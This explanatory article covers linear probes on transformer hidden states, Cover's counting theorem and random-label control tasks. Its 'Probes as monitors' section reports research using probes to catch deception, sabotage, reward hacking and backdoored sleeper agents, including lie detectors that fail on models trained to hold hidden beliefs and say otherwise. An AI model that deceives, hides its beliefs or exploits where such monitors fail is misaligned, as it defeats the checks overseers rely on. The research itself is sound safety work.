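# Linear probes on transformer hidden states: telling a generalising feature from a memorised lookup

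## What a probe is, and how a feature differs from a lookup

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network, often a language model, to predict some property of the network's input. The property can be almost anything with a label, such as whether a noun is plural, whether a statement is true, or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count probes among the most widely used tools for analysing neural networks. Companies have also begun to use probes to monitor models that serve the public.

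A probe can score highly for two reasons. The activations may contain a pattern that correlates with the property in general, in which case the probe will also work on inputs outside its training set. Or the probe may have memorised the answer to each training example, which is easy when the network supplies thousands of numbers per example. A score obtained by memorising doesn't show whether the probe works on other inputs.

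### Hidden states and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Both parts add their output to the list and leave the rest of it standing:

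state after layer ℓ = state after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

A hidden state is the vector for one token position after a given layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the running sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it, so a hidden state can hold leftovers from early processing alongside the information the model's answer depends on.

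No single coordinate of the stream has a special role. Rotating the whole stream, together with the weight matrices that act on it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect any one coordinate to represent truth, and a probe weighs all the coordinates together. Small models have hundreds of coordinates, and large ones have tens of thousands. The examples below use 4,096, a common size for mid-sized open models.

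### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for "this statement is true". The researcher collects statements, labels each one 1 (true) or 0 (false), runs each through the model and saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, often the last token of the statement. The model stays frozen throughout: its weights never change. Training concerns only the probe, which for a linear probe is

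z = w · h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The probe outputs "true" if z exceeds a threshold, normally zero. It has 4,097 adjustable numbers: 4,096 weights and the constant. Geometrically, the probe is a flat boundary in 4,096-dimensional space.

Logistic regression is the usual way to find w and b. It converts z into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and assigns a penalty of −log p to each true statement and −log(1 − p) to each false one. The penalty is close to zero for a confident correct output and large for a confident wrong one. Training adjusts w and b to lower the total. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) notes that this problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. If some flat boundary separates the training examples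 perfectly, however, scaling up w and b always lowers the total a little further, so no finite solution is best. Practitioners then stop early or add a penalty for large weights, and that choice influences which separating boundary they end up with.

The last step is to score the probe on held-out examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes an industrial version of the recipe at Google DeepMind. The team took hidden states from a middle layer, averaged w · h over all the tokens of a prompt, set the threshold on a separate validation set, and kept each prompt in only one of the training, validation and test sets.

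A slightly larger probe inserts a hidden layer of its own between the state and the final decision. With ten hidden units the formula becomes

z = v · max(0, W h + c) + b

where W has 10 rows of 4,096 weights, c holds ten constants and v ten output weights. The count is 40,960 + 10 + 10 + 1 = 40,981 parameters, ten times as many as before, and the boundary can now bend.

### Why researchers preferred simple probes

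Probing is older than the transformer. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to two groups who in 2015 trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for image networks the following year. They compared their probes to thermometers, which measure the temperature at many places without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, a linear probe on the raw input got 99% of the validation images wrong. The error then fell at almost every block of layers, to 31% at the last one.

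A network's layers cannot add information about an image that its pixels did not already contain, but deeper layers arrange the information they keep so that a linear probe can separate the classes more easily. The last layer of an image classifier is linear, so the earlier layers have to make the classes separable by a flat boundary, and a linear probe measures how far they have done so. A powerful classifier might succeed even on the raw pixels, so its success on a hidden layer would not show that the network had separated the classes. Belinkov quotes the same worry from early studies of language networks, that a complex probe may infer features the network does not use.

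Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020, in work that Belinkov reviews, that anyone who wants to estimate how much information a representation holds should use the most complex probe available. They are right about that, but most people who train probes want to know what information the network has made easy to extract.

A linear probe can memorise even though its formula is simple. Alain and Bengio had layers with millions of features, and warned that a probe with that many inputs could overfit and yield "entirely meaningless" measurements. To reduce the number of inputs, they pooled the features or kept a random subset. Whether a linear probe is simple enough to avoid overfitting depends on how many examples it has to fit.

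### A lookup and a feature, on forty statements

In an invented example, a researcher has 20 true statements (such as "Paris is the capital of France") and 20 false ones (such as "Spiders have six legs"), and a linear probe classifies all 40 correctly.

It could have done so if the researcher had assigned the labels by tossing a coin. To fit the labels exactly, the weights must satisfy 40 equations, one per statement, each requiring w · h to equal +1 or −1. There are 4,096 unknown weights. Unless one of the hidden states happens to be a combination of the others, a solution exists for every pattern of signs. (Cover's theorem gives the exact count of separable labellings for larger sets.)

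One such solution is a memorised lookup written as a linear formula. Each statement has a direction whose dot product is 1 with that statement's hidden state and 0 with each of the other 39. Adding the 40 directions, with a plus sign for true statements and a minus sign for false ones, gives a w that holds all 40 answers. For a statement that was not on the list, such as "Copper conducts electricity", the output is a sum of 40 accidental overlaps with stored examples. If those overlaps are unrelated to truth, the probe is right about half the time.

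Suppose instead that the model has a generalising feature and shifts the hidden states of true statements in the same direction, whether the topic is metals or capitals. A probe whose weights lie along that direction outputs "true" for the copper statement for the same reason it did for the Paris one.

A probe can score perfectly on its training data whether it has found a generalising feature or memorised the examples. Even a probe that could have memorised them may have found the feature. If the feature produces a large shift in the hidden states, logistic regression tends to find it, because a short weight vector along that shift already separates the examples. The capacity to memorise is a reason for suspicion, but only new inputs can show which the probe has done. The test needs many of them, because guessing on ten held-out statements gets eight or more right about one time in eighteen.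 Some researchers also retrain the probe on random labels to measure how much it can memorise.

A probe can also go wrong without memorising anything. If most of the false statements on the list contain the word "not", the probe may learn to detect negation, which is a real pattern that carries over to new inputs but a different property from truth. It will then do well on held-out statements from the same list but label the true statement "The Sun is not a planet" as false.

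### When the model has memorised

The model can also memorise during its own training, and whether it does is independent of whether the probe memorises. A language model has presumably memorised the capital of France, yet a probe may still find a general truth direction in its hidden states. Conversely, a model may work out its answers by a general rule while a badly trained probe memorises 40 training labels.

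Barez and colleagues describe grokking, in which a network at first relies on memorised answers while a circuit that solves the task in general slowly forms. Performance on new inputs jumps once that circuit dominates and the memorised answers drop out. A probe fitted before the jump could give a sound reading of a network that still relied on memorised answers.

A researcher can detect a memorising probe by testing it on examples kept out of its training set. Detecting a memorising model is much harder, because it requires inputs that were absent from the model's own training data. A statement held out from the list of forty may still have occurred thousands of times in that data.

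### Readable, general, used

People cite probe results to support three claims that each need separate evidence: that a probe can read the property from the hidden state, that the probe stays accurate on new inputs, and that the model itself uses the information the probe reads.

Readability is the weakest of them. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small, untrained digit-recognition network with random weights. The probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across its layers, because random transformations can make classes easier to separate. A probe can therefore read a property from a network that has learned nothing. A low probe score also doesn't show that a property is absent, since the model may encode it in a form that a flat boundary cannot pick out.

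How well a probe does on new inputs depends on how much they differ from its training data. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their plain linear probe missed 13.69% of the attacks in short test prompts, but 99.13% when the attack was inside a very long prompt full of harmless code. The probe did well on unseen short prompts, so memorisation cannot explain its failure on long ones. The more likely cause is that the probe averages over all the tokens, so a few suspicious ones have little effect among hundreds of thousands of harmless ones. A variant that replaced the average at test time with the highest value of a running average missed only 1.73% of the long-prompt attacks, but it raised the false alarm rate on harmless long prompts from 0.5% to 13.55%.

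A probe's accuracy can't show whether the model uses the property, because that is a question about cause and effect. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, gave models from four families the persona of a European scholar living in 1500. The models then affirmed 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, against 3% to 6% without the persona. Truth probes shifted towards "true" along with the answers, but removing the truth directions shrank the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%, which suggests that the effect depends little on those directions.

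That is good evidence against that conclusion, but it doesn't prove that the models ignore truth altogether. Barez and colleagues caution that behaviour can survive such a removal because the model stores the same information elsewhere or reaches the answer in another way. Ghosh is also more certain of the effect than of the mechanism.

### Probes as monitors

The distinction matters in practice because probes can monitor a model with almost no extra computation, since the model computes its hidden states anyway. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as language models doing the same job, and Google has deployed probes of this kind in Gemini. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) proposes using probes to catch models that exploit the grading of a task instead of doing it. *SynthDeception* (2026), from the research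 organisation FAR.AI, cites earlier results in which probes detected deception and sabotage better than monitors that see only a model's actions.

A monitor can work without proof that the model uses the property, but it must generalise from stand-in training examples to real cases, because developers have few genuine examples of the behaviour they most want to catch. In 2024 Anthropic built linear "defection detectors" for sleeper agents, models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The detectors' training data were small and generic, and required no special knowledge of the trigger. According to Barez and colleagues, the detectors still reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a triggered prompt scored higher than an ordinary one more than 99 times in 100, which a lookup could not have achieved. The Anthropic team attributed this to the two kinds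 of prompt lying so far apart in the hidden states that many directions would have separated them.

Other stand-ins have worked less well. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even a detector that scores 0.998 on this kind of measure may not be identifying malicious content. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 open models prompted to lie. All the detectors worked better on more capable models, but both probes' performance dropped sharply on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs and say the opposite.

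## Cover's theorem: how many labellings a linear readout can separate

The forty equations in the earlier example show that a probe can memorise its labels if it has at least one weight per example. With more examples than weights, the equations usually have no solution. The probe may still fit arbitrary labels, because it only needs to get the sign of each output right, which is easier than matching an exact value. Cover's theorem gives the exact number of labellings that a linear probe can fit, for any number of examples and weights.

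Thomas Cover worked on linear threshold units, pattern-recognition devices of the early 1960s that, like a linear probe, compare a weighted sum with a threshold. He stated and proved the theorem in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), a report for the US Air Force. The journal article that people usually cite followed in June 1965, according to Stanford's *Publications of Thomas M. Cover*. The count dates back to Ludwig Schläfli, a nineteenth-century Swiss geometer who counted the regions into which flat surfaces through one point divide a space. Several people later proved equivalent results. Cover gave a new proof, extended the count to curved boundaries and worked out how many random patterns a threshold unit can store.

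### The statement

A labelling divides a set of points into two classes. Each of N points can go into either class, so there are 2^N labellings: 1,024 for ten points, about a million for twenty. A labelling is linearly separable if some flat boundary has all the points of one class on one side and all the points of the other class on the other. Suppose for now that the probe has d free weights and no constant, so that its boundary has to pass through the origin. If the points are in general position, the number of linearly separable labellings is

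C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

Here (N−1 choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of N−1, which is zero when k is larger than N−1.

Points in d dimensions are in general position when every subset of d or fewer points is linearly independent. Random points from a smooth distribution such as a Gaussian satisfy this condition with probability one. Moving the points can change which labellings are separable, but the number of separable labellings stays the same as long as the points remain in general position.

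The separable labellings can be counted by counting Schläfli's regions. Each choice of weights is a point in a d-dimensional space, and each training example cuts that space in two, with weights on one side outputting "true" for the example and weights on the other outputting "false". Two sets of weights produce the same labelling exactly when they lie in the same region, so there are as many separable labellings as regions. With two weights, the cuts are N lines through the origin, which divide the plane into 2N regions. This matches the formula, which gives 2 × [1 + (N−1)] = 2N.

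Most probes also have a constant, b, which acts as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so it adds one to d. A probe with a constant on 4,096 coordinates has d = 4,097. For points in a plane, such a probe has d = 3, and general position means that no three points lie on a line.

### The proof

The proof adds one point at a time. Take a separable labelling of N points and add a new point. Any boundary that fits the old labels also puts the new point on one side or the other, so at least one label for the new point keeps the whole set separable. It remains to determine when both labels do.

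Both labels are possible for the new point exactly when some boundary that fits the old points passes through it. Tilting such a boundary slightly can put the new point on either side without changing how the old points are classified. Conversely, if weights u and v both fit the old labels, but u classifies the new point as true and v classifies it as false, then every mixture of u and v also fits the old labels. As the mixture shifts gradually from u to v, the output for the new point goes from positive to negative, so it must be zero at some mixture, and the boundary for that mixture passes through the new point.

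It remains to count the old labellings that a boundary through the new point can separate. Forcing the boundary through that point uses up one free weight. The old points then behave like their projections into a space with one dimension fewer, where C(N, d−1) of their labellings are separable. Each of those gains a second extension, which gives the recursion

C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1)

A single point has two labellings, both separable, so C(1, d) = 2 for any d of at least one, while C(1, 0) = 0. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a two-page teaching note, gets from there to the formula by applying the recursion to its own right-hand side:

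C(N, d) = C(N−1, d) + C(N−1, d−1)
= C(N−2, d) + 2C(N−2, d−1) + C(N−2, d−2)
= C(N−3, d) + 3C(N−3, d−1) + 3C(N−3, d−2) + C(N−3, d−3)

The multipliers 1, 1, then 1, 2, 1, then 1, 3, 3, 1 are rows of Pascal's triangle (the "choose" numbers). After N−1 steps, each term counts the separable labellings of a single point, which is 2 if at least one weight remains and 0 otherwise. The total is therefore twice the sum of the first d multipliers at that step.

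### Four points in the plane

Put four points at the corners of a square, (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and give the probe two weights and a constant. Then d = 3, and

C(4, 3) = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14

The probe can produce 14 of the 16 labellings. One of the two it can't produce is exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, so the corners (0,0) and (1,1) are false and the other two are true. The second is XOR with true and false swapped.

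No line can separate them, because the centre of the square would have to be on both sides of it. The centre is halfway between (0,0) and (1,1), so if both of those corners are on the false side, the centre is too. It is also halfway between (1,0) and (0,1), so if both of those corners are on the true side, the centre must be there as well.

The recursion also gives 14. The first three corners have eight labellings, all separable. In six of them, a separating line can pass through (1,1), so the fourth corner can take either label, which gives twelve labellings of the four corners. In the other two, (0,0) has one label and its two neighbours have the opposite one. The fourth corner must then share the neighbours' label, so these add only two more.

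If the fourth point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, the count is still 14, but the two labellings that no line can separate are now those that give the inner point one label and the three outer points the other.

A probe can separate XOR if it receives the product of the two coordinates as a third input. It then has four weights, including the constant, and can separate all 16 labellings. Cover extended the theorem to curved boundaries in the same way. The count holds for any family of surfaces whose formula is linear in its weights, provided that d counts all of those weights. If a probe on a language model's 4,096-coordinate hidden state also receives all the squares and pairwise products of the coordinates, it has 8,394,753 weights. The model's own layers can also supply the extra input, which is how a linear probe can sometimes read an XOR from a hidden state.

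### The same count as coin tosses

Dividing C(N, d) by 2^N gives the chance that a random labelling is separable:

P(N, d) = [(N−1 choose 0) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)] / 2^(N−1)

This is also the chance that N−1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d−1 heads. One published probe, whose write-up cites the theorem, uses ten neurons. With ten inputs and a constant, d = 11, and the chance falls as N increases, as follows.

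| Points (N) | Points per weight | Chance that random labels are separable |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 12 | 1.1 | 0.9995 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 0.94 |
| 22 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 2.7 | 0.07 |
| 40 | 3.6 | 0.002 |
| 48 | 4.4 | 0.00005 |

At 48 points, about 14 billion of the 281 trillion possible labellings are still separable, so a linear readout would perfectly fit a random labelling about five times in 100,000.

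Cover also described the process as a waiting time. Suppose a researcher adds random points one by one, labels each by tossing a fair coin, and stops when no linear boundary fits all the labels. The number of points the probe fitted before that has the same distribution as the number of tosses needed to get d heads. Its mean and median are both 2d.

### The shattering limit and the separation capacity

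People use "capacity" for two different numbers. One is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension (VC dimension), the size of the largest set of points that a family of classifiers can shatter, meaning that it can separate every labelling of the set. For linear probes the VC dimension equals d. They can separate every labelling of up to d points in general position, but with d+1 points they fail on exactly two labellings, such as XOR and its reverse in the plane.

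Learning theorists use the VC dimension to bound how far accuracy on new examples can fall below training accuracy. The bounds are useful when the number of training examples is much larger than the VC dimension. With fewer training examples, they don't rule out that a probe with perfect training accuracy does no better than guessing on new inputs.

The separation capacity is 2d, the number of points at which half of all labellings are separable. Cover proposed it as the natural measure of what a threshold unit can store. His proof confirmed the capacity of two random patterns per weight that experiments by the engineers Koford and Brown had suggested. Between d and 2d points, a perfect fit to random labels is more likely than not, but not certain. For example, a probe with 11 weights can't fit every labelling of 16 examples, but it can fit random labels 94% of the time.

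The change from "almost always" to "almost never" becomes sharper as d grows. For a large number of points N, Orhan approximates the chance of fitting random labels as the probability that a standard normal variable is below (2d − N)/√N. For d = 4,097, the capacity is 8,194 examples. By this approximation, the chance of fitting random labels is about 98% for 8,000 examples, about 1% for 8,400, and effectively zero for 12,000.

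### Five hundred examples and 4,097 weights

If a researcher trains a probe on 500 labelled statements and the hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, the number of statements is far below both numbers. If the hidden states are also in general position, a linear probe can separate all 2^500 labellings. As with the forty statements, perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the hidden states encode the property.

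Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, checked how often real probes are in this position. They study steering, which means adding a probe's direction to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour, and they often have few labelled examples relative to the number of coordinates. For each combination of six datasets and 28 layers, they rescaled every coordinate to the same spread and trained a linear support vector machine, another way of fitting a flat boundary, with a very heavy penalty on training errors. They counted a layer as separable if the machine made no training errors in at least one of three settings.

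It did so in 152 of 168 cases, or 90.5%. The count ranged from 22 of 28 layers for CounterFact, a set of factual claims, to 28 of 28 for sarcastic headlines. A perceptron, an older algorithm that corrects its weights after each mistake, reached zero errors in 144 cases.

The 16 remaining cases are hard to interpret because some runs ended with a warning that the algorithm had not converged, so a separating boundary may exist that it did not find. Gao and colleagues treat the result as a diagnostic and not as proof about any single layer.

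In their results, whether the training data was separable did not indicate how well a probe would generalise. Cities, a set of statements about cities, and HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, were each separable in 26 of 28 layers. On held-out examples, their tuned logistic probe scored between 98.8% and 99.9% on Cities across six models, using the best layer for each model, but only between 74.1% and 79.0% on HateXplain.

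The high score on Cities could have come from recognising cities that appeared in both the training and test sets. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with all the statements about a given city in the same set, so that a lookup by city would have failed, and the average was still 99.4%.

### When the labels carry a signal

Cover's fraction applies to labels unrelated to the points. If the hidden states encode the property, the examples are easier to separate than they would be with random labels, so a perfect fit remains likely for a larger number of examples. Candès and Sur (2018) calculated how much larger in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*.

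They approached the question through logistic regression, which has a finite best solution only if the two classes overlap. Asking whether logistic regression has a finite solution is therefore almost the same as asking whether the data are separable. (Points that lie exactly on the boundary are an exception, but in their setting this happens with probability zero.)

Candès and Sur assumed n examples with p coordinates drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and labels that follow a logistic model with some true weights. As n and p grow together, there is a threshold h for the ratio p/n. Above it the data are almost surely separable, and below it the classes almost surely overlap. The threshold is

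h = the minimum over t₀ and t₁ of E[(t₀Y + t₁YX − Z)₊²]

Here E is the average, X and Z are independent standard normal variables, and the subscript plus means that negative values are set to zero. Y is a label of +1 or −1, and the log-odds of +1 are β₀ + γX. The number β₀ sets how unequal the classes are, and γ sets how strongly the labels depend on the hidden state.

When β₀ and γ are both zero, the quantity in brackets is symmetric around zero, so setting its negative values to zero halves its mean square, to (t₀² + t₁² + 1)/2. The minimum is 1/2, at t₀ = t₁ = 0, which gives Cover's result that random labels stop being separable at two examples per weight.

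A signal lowers h. For γ = 1 and equal classes, the formula gives an h of about 0.44, or 2.3 examples per weight. This signal is weak, since even the true weights would classify only about two thirds of the examples correctly. As the signal grows without limit, h falls to zero, and no number of examples per weight is enough to guarantee a finite solution.

If a probe with balanced classes perfectly fits well over two examples per weight, that is evidence that the labels are related to the hidden states, because random labels would almost never allow such a fit. The fit doesn't identify the relation, though, since a probe that detects the word "not" instead of falsehood could also pass this test.

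Unequal classes also lower the threshold h, even when the labels carry no signal. If 90% of the labels belong to one class, h is 0.255, so random labels remain separable up to about 3.9 examples per weight. The boundary only has to cut off a small minority of the points, which is easier than cutting the set in half. With 4,096 coordinates and this class split, a probe could fit random labels on about 16,000 examples. Cover's figure of two examples per weight treats all labellings as equally likely, and in large sets nearly all of them are close to balanced. Class imbalance matters for monitoring because the bad cases are usually rare.

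Candès and Sur tested their thresholds on simulated data, drawing 50 datasets of 4,000 examples for each setting. With balanced random labels, a finite solution existed in every run with a ratio below 0.5. With the 90% split, where the predicted threshold was 0.255, a finite solution existed in every run below 0.24 and in none above 0.28.

They tested whether a dataset was separable with linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints. Here the sum is each training example's output multiplied by its label (+1 or −1), added over all examples. The constraints are that no example falls on the wrong side and that every weight lies between −1 and 1. If the maximum is above zero, the data are separable. This test is cleaner than waiting for a support vector machine to converge, and researchers could use it to report separability for a probe.

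Hidden states are not Gaussian, so these numbers may not hold exactly for them. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the threshold to elliptical distributions, a wider family that includes some with much heavier tails, and to other models for two-class labels. Hidden states may fall outside that family too.

### What happens to a new example

Cover also asked what a perfect fit to the training examples implies for a new one. He called a new point ambiguous if two boundaries that both fit all the training labels can put it in different classes. The proof of the recursion shows that the new point is ambiguous for exactly C(N, d−1) of the C(N, d) separable labellings.

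With 500 examples and 4,097 weights, that share is 100%. All labellings of 501 points are separable too, so any new statement in general position with the others is ambiguous, meaning that the training labels alone don't determine its classification. Its classification depends on which of the boundaries that fit the training labels perfectly the training procedure produces.

Adding examples reduces ambiguity slowly. For large d, nearly all new points are ambiguous up to two examples per weight. The ambiguous share then falls to a half at three examples per weight and a ninth at ten. For a probe with 11 weights and 48 examples, it is about a quarter. An unambiguous answer can still be wrong, and with random labels it would be right only half the time.

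Real classifiers do better than this because points in the same class may cluster together, and training procedures tend to put the boundary in the middle of the gap between classes. Cover deliberately set both effects aside. A generalising feature produces this kind of clustering, which is how the Cities probe could generalise even though, by Cover's count, it could have memorised its labels.

### Conditions that real probes break

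The theorem applies only to exact fits, and probes are rarely perfect. Cover listed counting the labellings that are separable with a few errors as future work. A simple upper bound on the chance of fitting random labels with a few errors is the chance of a perfect fit multiplied by the number of ways to change up to that many labels. For 11 weights and 48 examples, this bound is 0.24% for at most one error, 5.8% for at most two, and 91% for at most three, which is too loose to be useful. Three errors in 48 is 94% accuracy, so a nearly perfect score can lose almost all the support that the theorem would give a perfect one.

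Hidden states may also fail to be in general position. Three points on a line have only six separable labellings instead of eight, because no boundary can put the middle point on one side and both ends on the other. Points in special positions never have more separable labellings than C(N, d), so the theorem still gives an upper limit on memorising, but it no longer guarantees that every labelling fits. If 500 hidden states all lay in a 50-dimensional subspace, the probe would in effect have about 50 weights, and a perfect fit to random labels would be almost impossible.

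Real hidden states are more likely to lie close to a subspace than exactly in one. The directions of the small deviations still count as full dimensions in Cover's formula. A probe can use them to memorise labels, but only by giving them very large weights, so how much it memorises in practice depends on whether its training allows such weights.

Regularisation serves this purpose. Gao and colleagues add a ridge penalty, proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and try 100 strengths, keeping the one that does best on a validation set. Compared with a fixed penalty, tuning raised held-out accuracy at the best layer by about three percentage points on average, and from 72.6% to 79.0% for the largest Llama model on HateXplain.

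Tuning the penalty also made the probes more consistent. The team dropped a random fifth of the examples, retrained, and repeated this 20 times. They then compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The typical similarity was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a fixed one. Both kinds of probe had the same number of weights and so the same separation capacity. Cover's count can't distinguish them, because it establishes which boundaries exist, not which one training will produce.

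The ratio of examples to weights still matters after regularisation. When Gao and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller samples from the same layer, held-out accuracy closely followed a prediction based on that ratio, with a median correlation of 0.90 over 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer.

The most serious breach of the theorem's assumptions occurs when the readout's inputs depend on the labels. Suppose a researcher searches 4,096 coordinates for ten that separate 48 training examples. Ten coordinates fixed in advance have a five in 100,000 chance of perfectly separating the examples under random labels. But there are about 3.6 × 10²⁹ ways to choose ten coordinates. If the points are in general position for each choice, an average of nearly 2 × 10²⁵ of these choices will perfectly separate a random labelling. The five in 100,000 figure applies only if the researcher picked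 the coordinates without using those 48 labels, for example by using a separate set of statements.

A probe with its own hidden layer has the same problem. The ten-unit probe described earlier ends in a readout with only ten weights and a constant, but the 40,970 parameters that produce the readout's inputs were trained on the same labels. *Counting Function Theorem for Multi-Layer Networks* (Kowalczyk, 1993) extends Cover's count to networks whose first hidden layer consists of threshold units. Their maximum capacity is again two patterns per weight, including the first layer's weights. Ten such units on 4,096 coordinates could store up to about 82,000 random labels, whereas counting only the final readout's parameters gives 22. The probe's units are not threshold units, so 82,000 is only a rough guide, but it is closer to the truth than 22.

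## Random-label control tasks, from part-of-speech probes to reasoning models

Counting a probe's weights gives only a rough upper limit on how much it can memorise. Researchers can also measure how much a probe can memorise by training it on random labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) turned this idea into a test that is still in use. Hewitt and Liang worked with ELMo, a 2018 recurrent language model that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a running state forward instead of using attention. Each layer of ELMo has a vector of 1,024 numbers for every word, which a probe reads in the same way as a transformer's hidden state.

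### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang probed for part of speech using the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences in which every word has one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. A linear probe for this task computes one weighted sum per tag and outputs the tag with the highest sum.

A control task keeps the sentences but replaces their tags. For each word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary), Hewitt and Liang drew a tag at random and gave it to every occurrence of that word. If they drew the adjective tag for "dog", then "dog" counted as an adjective in every sentence. They drew the tags in the same proportions as in real text, which matters because classes of unequal size are easier to fit.

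The meaning of "dog" and its role in the sentence don't predict its random tag, and knowing that tag doesn't help predict the tag for "cat". The probe can therefore succeed only by identifying each word from its hidden state and returning the tag it memorised for that word. Cover's theorem explains why a linear readout can fit random labels, and the control task measures how well a particular probe fits them on a particular set of hidden states.

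This kind of lookup also works on held-out sentences, because most of their words appear in the training sentences too. The best possible score on the control task is the share of test words that appeared in training, plus some lucky guesses on the rest. An ordinary held-out test therefore can't show whether a probe is just looking up words. A probe could use the same shortcut on the real task, where storing the usual tag of every common word would let it tag new sentences fairly well.

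Selectivity is the probe's score on the real task minus its score on the control task. The results for ELMo's first layer were as follows.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes did almost equally well on the real tags, but their scores on the random tags differed by more than 20 points. The 1,000-unit probe's selectivity of 4.5 shows that it could have stored a tag for nearly every word, though it doesn't prove that the probe memorised the real tags. Its 97.3% on the real tags is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. The linear probe also scored a substantial 71.2% on the random tags.

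Hewitt and Liang also restricted the linear probe to computing all 45 tag scores from the same ten weighted sums of the coordinates. This probe has about 10,700 parameters, almost exactly as many as the ten-unit probe, which differs mainly in setting negative sums to zero before using them. The restricted linear probe got 64.0% of the random tags right, and the ten-unit probe got 80.6%. The full linear probe, with about 46,000 parameters, got 71.2%, so ranking the three probes by parameter count would not rank them by accuracy on random tags.

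### Which limits worked

Hewitt and Liang tried several ways of stopping probes from memorising. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten worked best for part of speech and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags. Cutting the 39,832 training sentences to 4,000 or 400 also helped. The probes still learned the real tags, because a general rule needs fewer examples than a list of words. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked too, but only at certain strengths, which they found by trial.

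Dropout, the most popular method at the time, did not improve selectivity. It sets a randomly chosen fraction of a probe's inputs and hidden units to zero at each training step. With 40% set to zero, the selectivity of the 1,000-unit probe fell from 4.5 to 4.1. Stopping training early also made little difference for part of speech.

Practitioners usually choose such methods because they narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. A probe that memorises each word's label scores well on both, so a method can close that gap without removing the memorised lookup.

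The results were less clear-cut on a harder task, predicting which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, each word type always attached to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. The closest equivalent of a linear probe scored 89.0% and 82.4%, a selectivity of 6.6, but it missed some grammatical information that the hidden-layer probe found. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might prefer the hidden-layer probe here. Selectivities from this task and the part-of-speech task aren't comparable, because this control was easier, with three possible behaviours per word instead of 45.

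Reducing the training data did not help on this task, because accuracy on the real labels fell sharply. Early stopping did improve selectivity for the probes with hidden layers.

### Two layers of ELMo

Several earlier studies had found that probes predict part of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe showed the same pattern, with 97.2% accuracy on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. But its selectivity rose from 26.0 on the first layer to 31.4 on the second, because the random tags were harder to memorise from the second layer, with accuracy falling from 71.2% to 65.2%.

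They suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which is closer to the input. A probe on that layer can use the word's identity as a clue to its tag, which could explain the extra 0.6 points even if the layer doesn't represent grammar any better. The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, but it does show that a small difference in accuracy between two layers is poor evidence that one of them represents a property better.

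### Should memorising count against a probe?

The sharpest criticism came from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the hidden state R reduces uncertainty about the tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the hidden state, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected log loss on new data can't be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. This definition therefore gives no reason to prefer a probe that is bad at memorising.

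Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. It gives "love" a single tag, although the word can be a noun or a verb, so it removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting. The ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unknown words. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, and they ask, "But why should we punish memorization?" People learn which words are nouns largely word by word, so memorising is part of knowing a language.

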